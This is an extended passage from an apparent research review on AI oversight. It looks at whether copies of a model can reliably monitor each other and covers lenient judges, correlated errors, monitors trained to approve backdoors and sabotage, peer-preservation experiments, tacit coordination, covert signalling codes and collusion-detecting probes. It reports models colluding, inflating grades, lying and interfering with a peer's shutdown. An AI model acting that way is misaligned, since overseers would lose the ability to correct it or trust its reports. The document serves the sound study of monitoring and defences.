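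A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. If the judge favours the replacement just as often, its choice doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, the judge's uncertainty on hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

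The remaining 10.4% was spread unevenly. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B was no more likely to choose its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, while the much larger Qwen2.5 72B was about 19 percentage points more likely to choose its own. Larger models tended to keep more of the bias after the correction. Asking judges to reason step by step reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others, much as Khullar and colleagues found for self-attribution.

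Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style as a clue to who had made a selection by having ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated their own and one another's selections. Several models rated their own higher, but this preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that hardly distinguished between them, placing at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

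Chae and colleagues then told the judges that a selection was their own or another model's, sometimes falsely. All ten gave higher average scores to selections labelled as their own. The label raised scores by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whoever had made the selection. This effect is not far in size from what Khullar and colleagues found, although they reported that stated authorship hardly mattered. A shift of 0.4 points is about 7% of the distance from 1 to 7, and half a point on Khullar and colleagues' scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Rating story ideas is also more subjective than rating insecure code, so a label can influence the result more. A developer can avoid the problem by not telling the monitor who wrote the patch.

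These results make it unlikely that a second instance will approve a bad patch mainly because it prefers its own work, at least if it sees the patch in a new conversation without a label. The uncertainty that Roytburg and colleagues identified is harder to remove. A monitor that approves a bad patch because it can't tell good from bad will do so no matter who wrote it, and a copy of the actor is likely to be uncertain about the same things as the actor.

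### Correlated errors

If the actor wrongly believes that a payment library rounds amounts up, it will write code that relies on this. A copy with the same belief will judge the code correct. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found this pattern when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The judge overstated the accuracy of less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company.

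Even different models often make the same mistakes. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Some agreement is inevitable, so measures of similarity usually subtract what chance would produce. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, making 82% in all. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 91%, a common measure of excess agreement is:

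(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

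Goel and colleagues also had nine judges mark other models' free-form answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. More accurate models deserve higher marks, but the relationship persisted after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%).

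Correlated errors also weaken a second check. Suppose that two checkers each miss 20% of bad patches. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same patches, both miss 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes, with a correlation of r between their misses:

share that both miss = 0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16r

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports values of r for several small open models answering questions that invite common misconceptions. The correlation between errors averaged 0.68 for separate runs of the same model and 0.40 for different models. The table applies these values to the two checkers.

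| Second checker | Correlation of misses | Bad patches that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 4% |
| Different small model | 0.40 | About 10% |
| Another run of the same small model | 0.68 | About 15% |
| Identical misses | 1 | 20% |

A second copy would thus reduce the misses from 20% to 15%, but a developer who assumed independence would expect 4%. A different model would miss fewer, but still more than twice as many as an independent checker. The exact figures would certainly differ for code review by leading models, since Begin and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion weights and a single collection of questions.

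Leading models from different companies may not be much more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation may be an artefact of the models having seen the outcomes of some events in training. Training models to give answers that people prefer may also contribute. Begin and colleagues found that such training raised the correlation between runs from 0.56 to 0.80 in one series of small models.

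*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may fail together simply because some questions are hard for everyone, so high correlations do not necessarily mean that the models share peculiar blind spots. Both checkers miss the same faulty patches in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the misses come from habits shared within one model family, a checker from another family should help. If the faults are hard for every current model, it may help more to run additional tests on the patch or give the checker more information.

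Results on shared mistakes may also overstate how hard it is for a copy to catch deliberate backdoors. If the actor makes a mistake because of a false belief about the library that its copy shares, neither instance knows that anything is wrong. But an actor that plants a backdoor on purpose knows what the code does, so a copy should have the knowledge to work this out too, although it could still fail to look in the right place. None of these studies compares how well copies catch honest mistakes with how well they catch planted ones.

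### Rewarding models for admitting faults

A developer can also train a model to report its own faults, as OpenAI researchers describe in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). Such a confession is almost the opposite of the lenient self-review that Khullar and colleagues studied, although they note that it also implicitly treats the work as the model's own. The format of the request therefore encourages leniency, but the reward encourages the model to admit faults.

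For this to work, the model must not lose more reward than it gains by admitting a fault. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for work that appears to succeed and 1 for an honest confession. If it takes a shortcut and admits it, it receives 2, while denying the shortcut earns only 1. But if the admission cancels the reward for the work, both choices earn 1, and the model has no reason to confess. Keeping the rewards separate solves this, but it also lets the model keep its reward for the shortcut.

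To reward confessions, as with a monitor's reports, the developer must be able to tell which ones are true. Otherwise, the model could learn to confess only to faults that the developer would have found anyway. Even an honest model can confess only to faults it knows about. If the actor wrongly believes that the library rounds up, it will report in good faith that the patch is correct, and a copy with the same belief will confirm it.

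## Monitors that recognise misbehaviour and approve it

A colluding monitor recognises that the patch is bad, unlike a copy that shares the actor's mistake. Researchers have studied such monitors by training models to cover for particular kinds of misbehaviour, and by testing whether ordinary models cover for another AI when given a reason to.

### Monitors trained to cover

Rivera and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, each with about 70 billion weights, to misbehave in five ways as actors and to cover for the same misbehaviour as monitors. They made three versions of each model, differing only in random details of the training. The table shows how much of each kind of misbehaviour the monitors approved. For sabotaged research advice, it includes only approvals where the monitor's reasoning identified the sabotage.

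| Misbehaviour | Untrained Llama | Trained Llama | Untrained Qwen | Trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that games a grading rubric | 1% | 95% | 16% | 95% |
| Wrong anatomy answers | 49% | 96% | 25% | 100% |
| Backdoors in Python code | 11% | 75% | 34% | 67% |
| Sabotaged advice on AI safety research | 14% | 94% | 12% | 100% |
| Distances given in furlongs | 0% | 100% | 27% | 100% |

The furlong, an old unit equal to an eighth of a mile, is harmless and is included because it is unrelated to the other four. If a remedy for one kind of cover also works on furlongs, shared subject matter can't be the reason.

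The monitors approve backdoors in Python but report them in C++, and they approve work that games a rubric only when the prompt indicates that no person will read the review. Outside these cases, the trained monitors were right 82 to 100% of the time, depending on the behaviour, compared with 61 to 92% for the untrained models. A developer who tested them only on ordinary work would therefore have thought they were good monitors.

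As actors, the trained models planted the backdoors they were supposed to plant in only 9% of cases for Llama and 3% for Qwen, but as monitors they approved most of the backdoors they saw. A model's behaviour as an actor can therefore be a poor guide to what it will approve, at least when training has shaped the two roles separately.

### Telling cover from inability

Because untrained models also approved most of the sabotaged advice, Rivera and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, read each response and decide whether the monitor had identified the sabotage before approving it.

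| Monitor | Llama, all approvals | Llama, sabotage identified | Qwen, all approvals | Qwen, sabotage identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79% | 14% | 71% | 12% |
| Trained to cover | 94% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained to cover, then trained on unrelated conversations | 40% | 17% | 97% | 97% |

The monitors trained to cover look only 15 to 29 percentage points worse than the untrained ones if all approvals count, but 80 to 88 points worse with the stricter count.

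The untrained models score 12 to 14% on the stricter count, although nobody had given them a reason to collude. They may have noticed a weakness in the advice without thinking it amounted to sabotage, or GPT-5.4 may sometimes have misread their reasoning. In either case, a similar rate in a suspect monitor would not be evidence of collusion, because an innocent monitor would score about the same on this test.

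The stricter count can also make a monitor look better than it is. After further training on unrelated conversations, Llama's rate of knowing approval fell from 94% to 17%, but it still approved 40% of the sabotaged advice. In more than half of those approvals, its reasoning did not identify the sabotage. It may have become worse at recognising sabotage, or it may have stopped writing down what it recognised. A developer needs to count both knowing approvals and all approvals, because sabotaged advice does the same harm whether or not the monitor recognised it.

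Another test changes only the apparent author, so it does not rely on the monitor's reasoning. Rivera and colleagues showed monitors the same wrong anatomy answer twice, attributing it once to the monitor itself or an unnamed AI and once to a person or a named competing model. They used only 28 questions at a time, though in nine prompt formats. The test works only if whether a monitor covers for an answer depends on who wrote it, so it would miss the Python backdoors, which the monitors approve regardless of author.

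### Retraining on one caught behaviour

Suppose a developer catches a monitor covering for one kind of misbehaviour. It can retrain the monitor to report that kind, but the monitor may also be covering for others that the developer has not found. To see whether retraining would reach those too, Rivera and colleagues treated the gaming of rubrics as the caught behaviour and the other four as uncaught. They obtained honest reviews of 300 submissions that gamed a rubric, along with a dishonest review of each, and compared four ways of using them:

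- Imitation trains the monitor to write the honest reviews.
- Preference trains it to favour the honest review over the dishonest one.
- Suppression makes the dishonest reviews less likely, while the monitor practises honest reviews of work with nothing wrong.
- Weight difference trains one copy on the honest reviews and another on the dishonest ones, then adds the difference between the two changes to the monitor's weights.

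| Retraining | Caught behaviour flagged | Uncaught behaviours approved, Llama | Uncaught behaviours approved, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1% | 91% | 92% |
| Imitation | 98% | 19% | 18% |
| Weight difference | 99% | 17% | 14% |
| Suppression | 88% | 16% | 20% |
| Preference | 98% | 27% | 46% |
| Unrelated conversations | 64% (Llama), 0% (Qwen) | 56% | 93% |

With three of the four methods, cover for the uncaught behaviours fell to between 14 and 20% on average, and to between 10 and 32% in individual versions of the models. This is a large improvement from 300 examples of a different behaviour, but its size cannot be inferred from the results on the caught behaviour. Imitation, preference and weight difference all left only 1 to 2% of the rubric gaming unreported, yet on Qwen, preference left more than twice as much cover for the uncaught behaviours as the other two.

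Training on unrelated conversations was a control for the effect of further training in general. It did nothing useful on Qwen. On Llama it removed more than a third of the cover, which suggests that the cover was fairly easy to train away in that model and that some of the other methods' success there came from the extra training itself rather than its content.

### What remained after retraining

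The 14 to 20% is close to the share of the same items that the untrained models miss, 18% for Llama and 25% for Qwen, but the remaining approvals cannot all be explained by inability to spot the misbehaviour. After the weight-difference method, Llama still approved 44% of the answers in furlongs, although it had missed none of them when untrained. After imitation, Qwen knowingly approved 42% of the sabotaged advice, compared with 12% before it was trained to cover. Llama may have been unable to spot the wrong anatomy answers, since it approved about half of them after imitation and had missed 49% of them when untrained.

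The comparison is also flawed because the 18% and 25% use the stricter count for sabotage, which leaves out most of the honest misses on the hardest items. If every approval counts, the untrained models approved about 35% (Llama) and 39% (Qwen) of the bad items, while the monitors retrained by the three better methods approved roughly 14 to 22%. The retrained monitors were therefore better than the models they started from.

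To cover for sabotage selectively, a monitor has to recognise it, so learning to cover probably taught the models what sabotage looks like. Retraining then changed their verdicts without removing that knowledge. Llama approved 79% of the sabotaged advice before this training and 4% after it had learned first to cover for sabotage and then to imitate honest reviews. It would be rash to expect the same drop in a monitor that was never trained to cover for sabotage.

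Retraining reduced the cover even when the monitors saw no examples of the caught misbehaviour. Training on honest reviews of 633 submissions that contained no misconduct removed 78% of the cover for the uncaught behaviours, compared with 81% for imitation. Training on honest replies to the pressure scenarios in the MASK benchmark removed between 37% and 83%, depending on the method, but the method that removed the most also made the monitors worse at judging items they had no reason to cover for. These results suggest that the monitors learned something general, such as that this reviewer is honest. This may have generalised easily because all five kinds of cover belonged to one fictional assistant and shared one set of weights. If a monitor had several unrelated reasons to cover, correcting one might have less effect on the others.

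Retraining had side effects that the average rate of cover does not reflect. In the paired anatomy test, imitation narrowed the gap on Llama partly by making the monitor worse at flagging wrong answers attributed to others, which fell from 96% flagged to about 60%. The weight-difference method kept this rate above 90% and raised detection of the protected answers to 89% on Llama and 72% on Qwen. But it also led the monitor to flag some correct answers, and in one version of Llama it reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 94% to 69%.

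### What trained collusion can show about the natural kind

These experiments show that a model can recognise misbehaviour, approve it and still monitor everything else well. They also provide a test for detection methods, because researchers put the cover there on purpose and know what a method should find. A method that misses this cover, even though the monitor openly describes it in its reasoning, will probably miss subtler kinds. Success is much weaker evidence that a method works in general, because cover that arises naturally may be harder to see or remove.

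The experiments do not measure how often ordinary training produces collusion, since the 91% reflects how well the monitors' training worked. They also do not test the game-theoretic incentive to cover for the actor, because the trained monitors follow rules about subject matter and authorship and need not have the actor's success as a goal. A copy that shared the actor's aims would have no obvious reason to approve backdoors in Python but report them in C++. It would presumably cover for the actor wherever doing so served those aims, and retraining might make it more careful about when it did so. Rivera and colleagues did not test whether retraining removed the disposition to cover or only suppressed it.

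The monitors also never monitored a copy of themselves at work. They reviewed fixed submissions, mostly written by other models. This made the comparison between monitors fair, but it left out anything a monitor might recognise in the work of a copy of itself.

### Peer preservation

In spring 2026, Potter and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley and the University of California, Santa Cruz reported that seven language models sometimes protected another AI, although nobody had trained or prompted them to. The researchers call this peer preservation. They gave the models tasks that would lead to the other AI's shutdown if the models did them faithfully. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) lists the models tested as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

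Three of the six scenarios are about evaluation. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, describes them:

- The monitor reads a year of financial results and gives the peer a grade from A to C. The results show steady losses, so the company's guidelines require a C, which triggers a shutdown.
- The monitor scores 20 of the peer's outputs. They are bad enough that an honest score would put the peer below the threshold for staying in service.
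- The monitor does a similar evaluation in two conditions, one with a warning about oversight and one without.

The other three scenarios gave the monitor an opportunity to interfere directly with the shutdown or with the deletion of the peer's weights.

The grading scenarios are the closest to collusion in the narrow sense, and some of the reasoning would meet the standard Rivera and colleagues set. The researchers asked the models to think on a scratch pad and told them nobody would monitor it. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct, and reasoned that this would lift its peer above the threshold. It would not have needed those justifications if it had failed to notice the mistakes.

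Some models also graded honestly when they thought people were watching and inflated the scores when they thought nobody was. Inability doesn't easily explain this, since the same models could grade properly. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of being watched, because the warning also threatened the monitor with retraining or replacement if it disobeyed, which might have made it more careful as well as more honest.

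Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro acted to save a peer's weights in up to 97%. These rates, the most widely quoted, show how strong the tendency to protect peers can be, but they don't measure how often a monitor would pass bad work when grading. The Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet reports that GLM-4.7 most often protected its peers by supplying false data, which may be more relevant here.

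Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly. It called the shutdown unethical, argued that its peer deserved an appeal and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it. This still interferes with oversight, but it isn't collusion, because the overseer knows the evaluation hasn't taken place. Developers can deal with an open refusal much more easily than with an inflated grade.

### The effect of a past relationship

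The scenarios also described how the monitor and its peer had worked together before. A good peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral one 5.2 and a bad one 2.1. This information appeared in a company file, the monitor's instructions or a summary of its memories. Models protected trusted peers considerably more, but all seven protected even uncooperative peers to some extent.

The replication repeated the experiment with five of the models, using 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. In most scenarios, protection again increased with the quality of the relationship. The rates were less stable, falling within 10 percentage points of the original for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but more than 20 points away for Gemini 3 Flash, which had produced the 99.7% figure. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged setup, they also got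 different results, possibly because Google had altered the model. With 50 trials, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the replication is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Its most informative experiment replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI. There was no sign of special loyalty between AIs, although with so few trials in each condition, differences of up to 20 points could easily go unnoticed. The models may simply be reluctant to give a bad report that would hurt somebody.

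If so, peer preservation is a different problem from the one the theory of copies describes. In the payment example, the backdoor itself would not matter to a monitor that aims only to spare the actor, and the monitor might readily report the patch if doing so did not harm the actor.

### Objections to the experiments

Potter and colleagues do not know why the models behave this way. Their suggested explanations include role-play, imitation of patterns in the training text, an overly broad idea of harm and a genuine motive to preserve others. Role-play is a serious possibility because the scenarios take place at a fictional company called OpenBrain, and a rescue is an obvious next step in a story about a trusted colleague facing shutdown. Smith and colleagues' doubts about prompted lies also apply here, because a model acting out a familiar plot may have no stable preference behind its actions.

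Roman Dushkin, who heads a Russian IT company, makes a related objection in Kommersant's *ИИ своих не бросает*. The scenarios call the other AI a "peer", which can mean a node in a network but also an equal or a colleague, and he argues that the second meaning encouraged solidarity. The result with human employees doesn't settle this, because a model that imitates loyal colleagues would protect a human colleague too. A better test would describe the other system neutrally, with no shared history, and measure how much protection remained.

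Dushkin also recommends giving oversight to relatively primitive AI, on the theory that smarter models absorb more human ethics. The replication offers some evidence against this, because protection tended to decrease, though not steadily, as models in the Qwen3.5 family grew from 2 billion to 397 billion weights. Some of the apparent protection in small models may be confusion, since the smallest often failed to look up its history with the peer until the researchers added a reminder.

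Confusion is a less likely explanation for larger models. When Kimi K2.5 acted to save a peer's weights, its reasoning almost always contained an acknowledgement that this conflicted with its instructions, along with a justification. More reasoning increased protection of peers in Gemini 3 Flash but decreased it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, so a developer cannot rely on more reasoning to make a monitor honest.

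Kahn describes Google DeepMind research on earlier experiments in which models schemed to avoid their own shutdown. The research found that much of this behaviour depended on prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal, and that it nearly disappeared without them. Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her reply answers this objection about wording, but not the one about friendship and trust scores.

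The team also ran some scenarios with software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often acted to save its peer. The tools were realistic, but the situation was the same. Few real monitors are told that they have a friendly history with the system they are grading and that it will be shut down if it fails.

A separate experiment suggests that results vary a good deal between models. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, gave shutdown decisions to GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Some overrode the instructions, some refused on principle and some complied fully. Mentioning a peer in the story also raised the rate at which GPT-4o protected itself from 1% to 43%, and the rate for Gemini 3 Flash from 2% to 83%. A settled wish to survive probably wouldn't depend so much on whether a peer was mentioned, so this fits the view that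 the models respond to the kind of story they are in.

### A single sentence about consequences

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three models judge 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. Instead of a story, they added at most one sentence about the consequences of the scores. Low scores meant that the judged model would have to be retrained in one condition, and that it would be shut down permanently in another. In a third, high scores meant that it would be deployed to millions of users.

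All three sentences made the judges more lenient on borderline harmful answers. On one set of about 150 such answers, the share that judges called unsafe fell by 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the judge and the sentence. The largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, occurred when a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was told that high scores would lead to wide use.

This pattern only partly resembles a mild form of peer preservation. If the judges were protecting the other model, they should have reacted more strongly to permanent shutdown than to retraining, but on these answers every judge reacted less strongly. The leniency about wide use fits better with protection, since being deployed is a reward, though Gupta and colleagues think it reflects a general habit of avoiding conflict. They did not test adding a sentence unrelated to consequences, so some of the shift may be an effect of changing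 the prompt at all.

DeepSeek-R1 was the only judge with readable reasoning. A keyword search of its reasoning in 4,560 judgements found no mention of the consequences. These approvals would therefore not count as collusion under Rivera and colleagues' test, and may be closer to the unintended leniency that models show towards their own work. However, the search would also have found no mention if a model had deliberately let the consequences influence its verdict and kept this out of its reasoning.

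A developer can remove much of the incentive by not telling the monitor what will happen to the actor. In the payment example, the monitor needs only the patch and a question about whether it is safe. But a capable monitor may have learned from its training data that developers retrain models they catch planting backdoors. None of these experiments measured how a monitor behaves when it infers the consequences without being told.

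## Experiments on coordination and hidden messages between models

A monitor can decide alone to cover for a peer, as the models in the peer-preservation experiments did. But if two monitors read the same patch, both have to cover for the model that wrote it, and an actor that signals its monitor has to send a message the monitor will understand. Game theory suggests that copies of a model would be good at both coordinating and signaling, since whatever stands out to one copy should stand out to the other. Experiments from 2026 measure how often models make the same choice without communicating, and how well detectors identify hidden messages between them.

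### Matching without messages

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions from each city. The questions have no correct answer. The models had to either pick any answer, guess what another participant would choose, or try to choose the same answer as a partner. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the answers in varying order.

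The coordination index is the chance that two choosers drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. If n choosers take part and m of them give a particular answer, then:

coordination index = sum of m(m − 1) over all answers / n(n − 1)

Suppose ten choosers split 6, 3 and 1 between three answers. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw one chooser and then another. Both gave the most popular answer in 6 × 5 = 30 of them, and both gave the second most popular in 3 × 2 = 6. The one chooser who gave the third answer matches nobody, so the index is 36/90, or 0.4.

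Matching is harder when there are more answers to choose from, so Aharon and colleagues multiply the index by the number of answers. People who choose at random therefore average 1 on any question. The group in the example would score 1.2 if the question had three answers, which is hardly better than chance, and 4 if it had ten.

The main comparison used seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. When told just to pick, the models matched one another more often than people did. When told to guess or to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

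Skill at anticipating a partner probably explains little of the models' lead at picking. People who are free to pick anything give personal answers, which vary, while a language model tends to repeat its answer. The index cannot distinguish a shared habit from a successful attempt to predict someone else. This may not matter much for collusion, since two monitors with the same habit would make the same choice anyway.

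The models did worst where people relied on culture. On the Nottingham questions, they tended to choose whatever was central in the set of answers, while people used a wider range of cues. Asking the models for the answer that was most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above. Asking for the answer that stood out most to humans had little effect, even though that is roughly the definition of a focal point. The models apparently had the cultural knowledge but did not use it unless the prompt mentioned culture.

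More reasoning did not improve matching, and GPT-OSS's higher reasoning settings sometimes made it worse. The larger version often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first answer on the list. That rule works only if the partner gets the list in the same order, which the experiment deliberately prevented.

Matching improved substantially when the models came from a single family, because their answers varied less. This result is the most directly relevant to copies of the same model, whose answers presumably vary even less.

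Aharon and colleagues also tried a bargaining game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players each say who should get each disk on a board. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. GPT-OSS played against the recorded choices of university students. With the ordinary prompt, the students earned 32.0 on average against the 120B version and 18.8 against the 20B version, while the model earned about 28.5 in both cases. The larger model was better at avoiding disputes, but its partner got nearly all of the benefit.

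### From word games to code review

These games do not show that a monitor would cover for an actor. The players in a word game all want to match, but a monitor that prefers to report a backdoor gains nothing from knowing what the actor wants. The players also see the same question and the same possible answers, while an actor writing code and a monitor reviewing it have different instructions and choices. Aharon and colleagues did not test whether models still match when their roles differ.

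Two monitors that read the same patch are a closer fit. In the earlier example, each should cover only if it is more than 60% confident that the other will. High agreement between copies would help them reach that confidence only if they agree on covering. Two copies that each independently cover 90% of the time make the same choice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the probability is the same if each independently reports 90% of the time. A developer would much prefer the copies that usually report, but the coordination index is the same in both cases.

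The failures are somewhat reassuring, since models that fall back on list order when the answer is not obvious may not coordinate reliably in unfamiliar situations. But two copies deciding whether to approve or report a patch have only two options and share the same instructions and training, so this is probably an easier problem than most of the Nottingham questions.

### Rewording a message to see who reacts

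If the actor and the monitor share a secret, the actor can send a message that looks ordinary to every other reader. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, looks for such messages by their effect on behaviour. If the exact wording carries a code, rewording the message should change what the intended partner does but not what an outsider does in the same position. This test compares what the two readers do with a message, whereas the steganographic gap compares what each could work out from it when an auditor asks.

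The experiments used simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, all run by DeepSeek V4 Flash. In some markets, two of the sellers had a bonus that depended on their combined profit. In some of these, a private instruction also gave them a code that let one seller use remarks about the market to tell its partner whether to keep its price or lower it. After the markets closed, Denamganaï replayed the partner's recorded prompts, with the message either unchanged or reworded to mean the same thing. A fresh copy of the same model, serving as an outsider, received the same prompts without the private instruction or the partner's notes.

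The size of a reaction is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities of each response before and after rewording. Suppose the partner keeps its price in 80% of replays and lowers it in 20%, and after rewording it keeps its price in 20% and lowers it in 80%. The reaction is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6. If the outsider's reaction is 0.05, the gap between them is 0.55. Denamganaï also subtracts the difference that would arise by chance between two sets of replies to the same prompt.

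| Market | Gap between partner and outsider | Markets flagged by a monitor reading all sellers |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, intention stated openly | −0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Private code | 0.59 | 6 of 10 |
| Private code and a stated intention | 0.48 to 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

The gap between the partner's and the outsider's reactions to rewording was large wherever there was a code and close to zero elsewhere. With the code alone, the gap came entirely from the partner, since the outsider's reaction was zero in the original run. The outsider did respond when the other seller stated an intention in plain words, which suggests it was not just ignoring the messages. That response was slight (0.05, with an interval that barely excludes zero), perhaps because the outsider had no reason to trust a competitor.

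Claude Haiku 5.5 served as a monitor that read messages and judged whether the market contained collusion. When it read only the messages of the seller who might be sending the code, it flagged none of the 50 markets. No reader could have used these messages alone to tell markets with the code from the matching markets without it, because the seller's remarks came from a script and Denamganaï gave them the same distribution in both. The monitor also answered no when the seller stated its intention openly, though one seller announcing its own price does not look much like collusion.

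When the monitor read every seller's messages, it flagged 35 of the 40 markets with collusion and 9 of the 10 without it, for a balanced accuracy of 0.49. It never named the colluding pair and was useless for finding the hidden code. However, its flags on the markets without collusion were not clearly wrong, because sellers there openly discussed price floors without being told to, and a competition regulator might have flagged them too.

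### What the rewording test would miss

A code can depend on a message's content instead of its wording. If the actor mentions the weather when a backdoor is real and the time when it is not, a faithful rewording keeps the signal, so neither reader reacts to the rewording. Denamganaï shows that the gap must then be zero. The gap was also zero when the sellers had a shared bonus and no code, so the test cannot detect collusion that needs no message. A pair with a harmless private shorthand might show a gap without colluding, a problem Denamganaï leaves for later work.

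Conventions carried by shared weights are a more serious problem for copies, because the outsider would follow them too. The steganographic gap has the same problem. In the payment example, the monitor starts from a blank conversation and sees only the patch and its description. A fresh copy given the same prompt is identical to the monitor, so the gap is zero apart from chance, whatever the weights contain.

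Denamganaï proposes adding a model from another provider as an outsider, which would have the public history but not the weights. If the gap grew, the weights would be a likely explanation. However, the outsider may be more or less sensitive to wording, so the developer would also need to know how both models react when ordinary messages are reworded.

The results come from one model in one kind of market, with ten markets in each condition. The colluding sellers did not know about the test. Their instructions gave them the code and a script sent the messages, which is help that real colluders might lack. The experiment therefore shows that a model can follow such a code, but it does not show that a model would invent one. The partner acted on the code in 35 of 36 hours during calibration, but in only 59 of 90 when the messages also stated an intention in plain words.

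### Probes on several agents

A developer that runs all of the agents can look for collusion in their activations. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, NARCBench, for testing this on groups. Its core set has 50 scenarios, from medicine to military affairs, in which a committee of four agents votes between two options. In half of the runs, some of the agents first agree in a private channel to steer the vote. Rose and colleagues trained probes on these runs and applied them, without retraining, to six other kinds of scenario, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. They also tested the same probes on a game of blackjack in which one player secretly tells another when to raise its bets.

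The probe scores each agent, and the detector combines the four scores into one verdict about the group. Suppose the scores are 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2. One method takes the highest score, 3.0. Another subtracts the average of the lower two from the average of the upper two, which gives 2.8 − 0.3 = 2.5. If the scores were 3.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the highest would still be 3.0, but the difference would fall to 1.5. The difference is more useful for finding a pair, and the highest score is more useful for finding one agent that stands out. No method was best in all of Rose and colleagues' tests, and they argue that probably none is best for every group size and signal strength.

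The detectors separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly on the committee scenarios. They did about as well on blackjack, where the best of five methods for each of four open models had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. This is impressive for probes trained only on committee meetings, but there were just 20 colluding and 20 honest games, and choosing the best method after seeing the results inflates the scores. The University of Oxford, where most of the team works, reports in *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) that the probes still worked on the other new scenarios, but less reliably.

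Monitors that read the conversation had little success detecting collusion in blackjack. Even strong Claude models could not separate colluding games from honest ones without examples of the kind of signal used. Given examples from the committee scenarios used to train the probes, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games. When the team told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it flagged every game, colluding or honest. Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, since the agents were open models that were probably no more capable than the monitor. The players had agreed on their signals in private, and the table talk apparently contained too little evidence for a monitor that did not know about that agreement.

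In all of these experiments, the agents were told to collude. Rose and colleagues also tested their detectors on other researchers' experiments in which agents had colluded without being told to. In one of these, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor reading the transcripts would have found almost nothing. The probes worked only partly on uninstructed collusion, which suggests that it looks somewhat different inside the model from instructed collusion.

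### Do the probes detect a decision or an instruction?

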